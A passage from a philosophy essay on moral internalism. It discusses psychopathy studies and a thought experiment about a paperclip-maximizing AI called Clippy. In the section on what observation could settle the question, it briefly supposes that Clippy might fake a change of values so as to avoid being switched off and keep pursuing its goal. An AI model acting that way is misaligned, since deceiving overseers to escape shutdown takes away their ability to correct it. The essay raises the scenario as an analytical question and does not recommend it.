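In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported an experiment with ten psychopaths and ten other inmates of high-security hospitals in England. He told them short stories in which a child at school either harmed someone, for example by hitting another child, or only broke a rule, for example by talking in class. Blair asked whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher had said it was allowed. Even young children usually answer that talking would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong.

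The psychopaths failed to make this distinction. They tended to say that talking in class would be wrong even with the teacher's permission, whereas Blair had expected them to treat hitting as merely against the rules. They were also less likely than the other men to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. Some philosophers took the results to show that psychopaths don't fully grasp what "wrong" means, in which case they are not examples of people who know what is right and don't care. But the study included only ten psychopaths, and Blair suggested another explanation, that men who hoped to be released wanted to show how seriously they now took the rules.

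Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove this motive in a larger study in 2012, with 109 imprisoned offenders who had varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the offenders that people judge half of the acts on a list wrong even when no rule forbids them, and asked them to pick out those acts. An offender could no longer make a good impression by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict the offenders' accuracy, though IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

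This weakens the argument from Blair's results, but it is far from proving that psychopaths know what is wrong and are unmoved by it. Someone could solve the task by knowing what *other people* think is wrong, and Clippy could do that without making any moral judgements of its own. Neither study measured whether the men felt any pull toward doing what they called right. Their crimes don't show that they felt none, because people can feel such a pull and ignore it. The same problem applies to Sinhababu's meat-eaters, who may feel reluctant to eat meat but like it enough to eat it anyway.

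### What observation could settle

Suppose someone built a paperclip maximizer, Clippy, and taught it everything. If it kept making paperclips, that would seem to refute the internalist claim that moral knowledge motivates every mind that has it. An internalist could answer that Clippy's indifference shows it hadn't understood morality. To keep this answer from making the claim true by definition, we would need to agree beforehand on a test of understanding that doesn't mention motivation. We might ask Clippy to judge new cases as well as thoughtful people do and to explain the moral differences between them. An internalist who thinks moral understanding consists partly in caring would still not accept that passing this test is enough.

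If Clippy stopped the line instead, we would have to find out why. It might only be pretending to have changed, since a machine that seems to care about children is less likely to be switched off and so can make more paperclips later. Or its studies might have damaged its goal in a way that didn't depend on whether what it learned was true.

Studying many minds would tell us more than studying one. If minds that started with very different goals came to care about the same things as they learned more, and gave similar reasons, internalist realists would have predicted it and most of their opponents would not. The evidence would be stronger if the minds had never met, because agents that have to live together may come to share values just by getting used to cooperating. If the minds still cared about different things, that would be strong evidence against internalist realism, but it would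 not surprise externalist realists.

None of these experiments would test the error claim directly. Chappell and Street could make the same predictions about Clippy, watch it run the factory for a thousand years as predicted, and still disagree about whether it was making a mistake.
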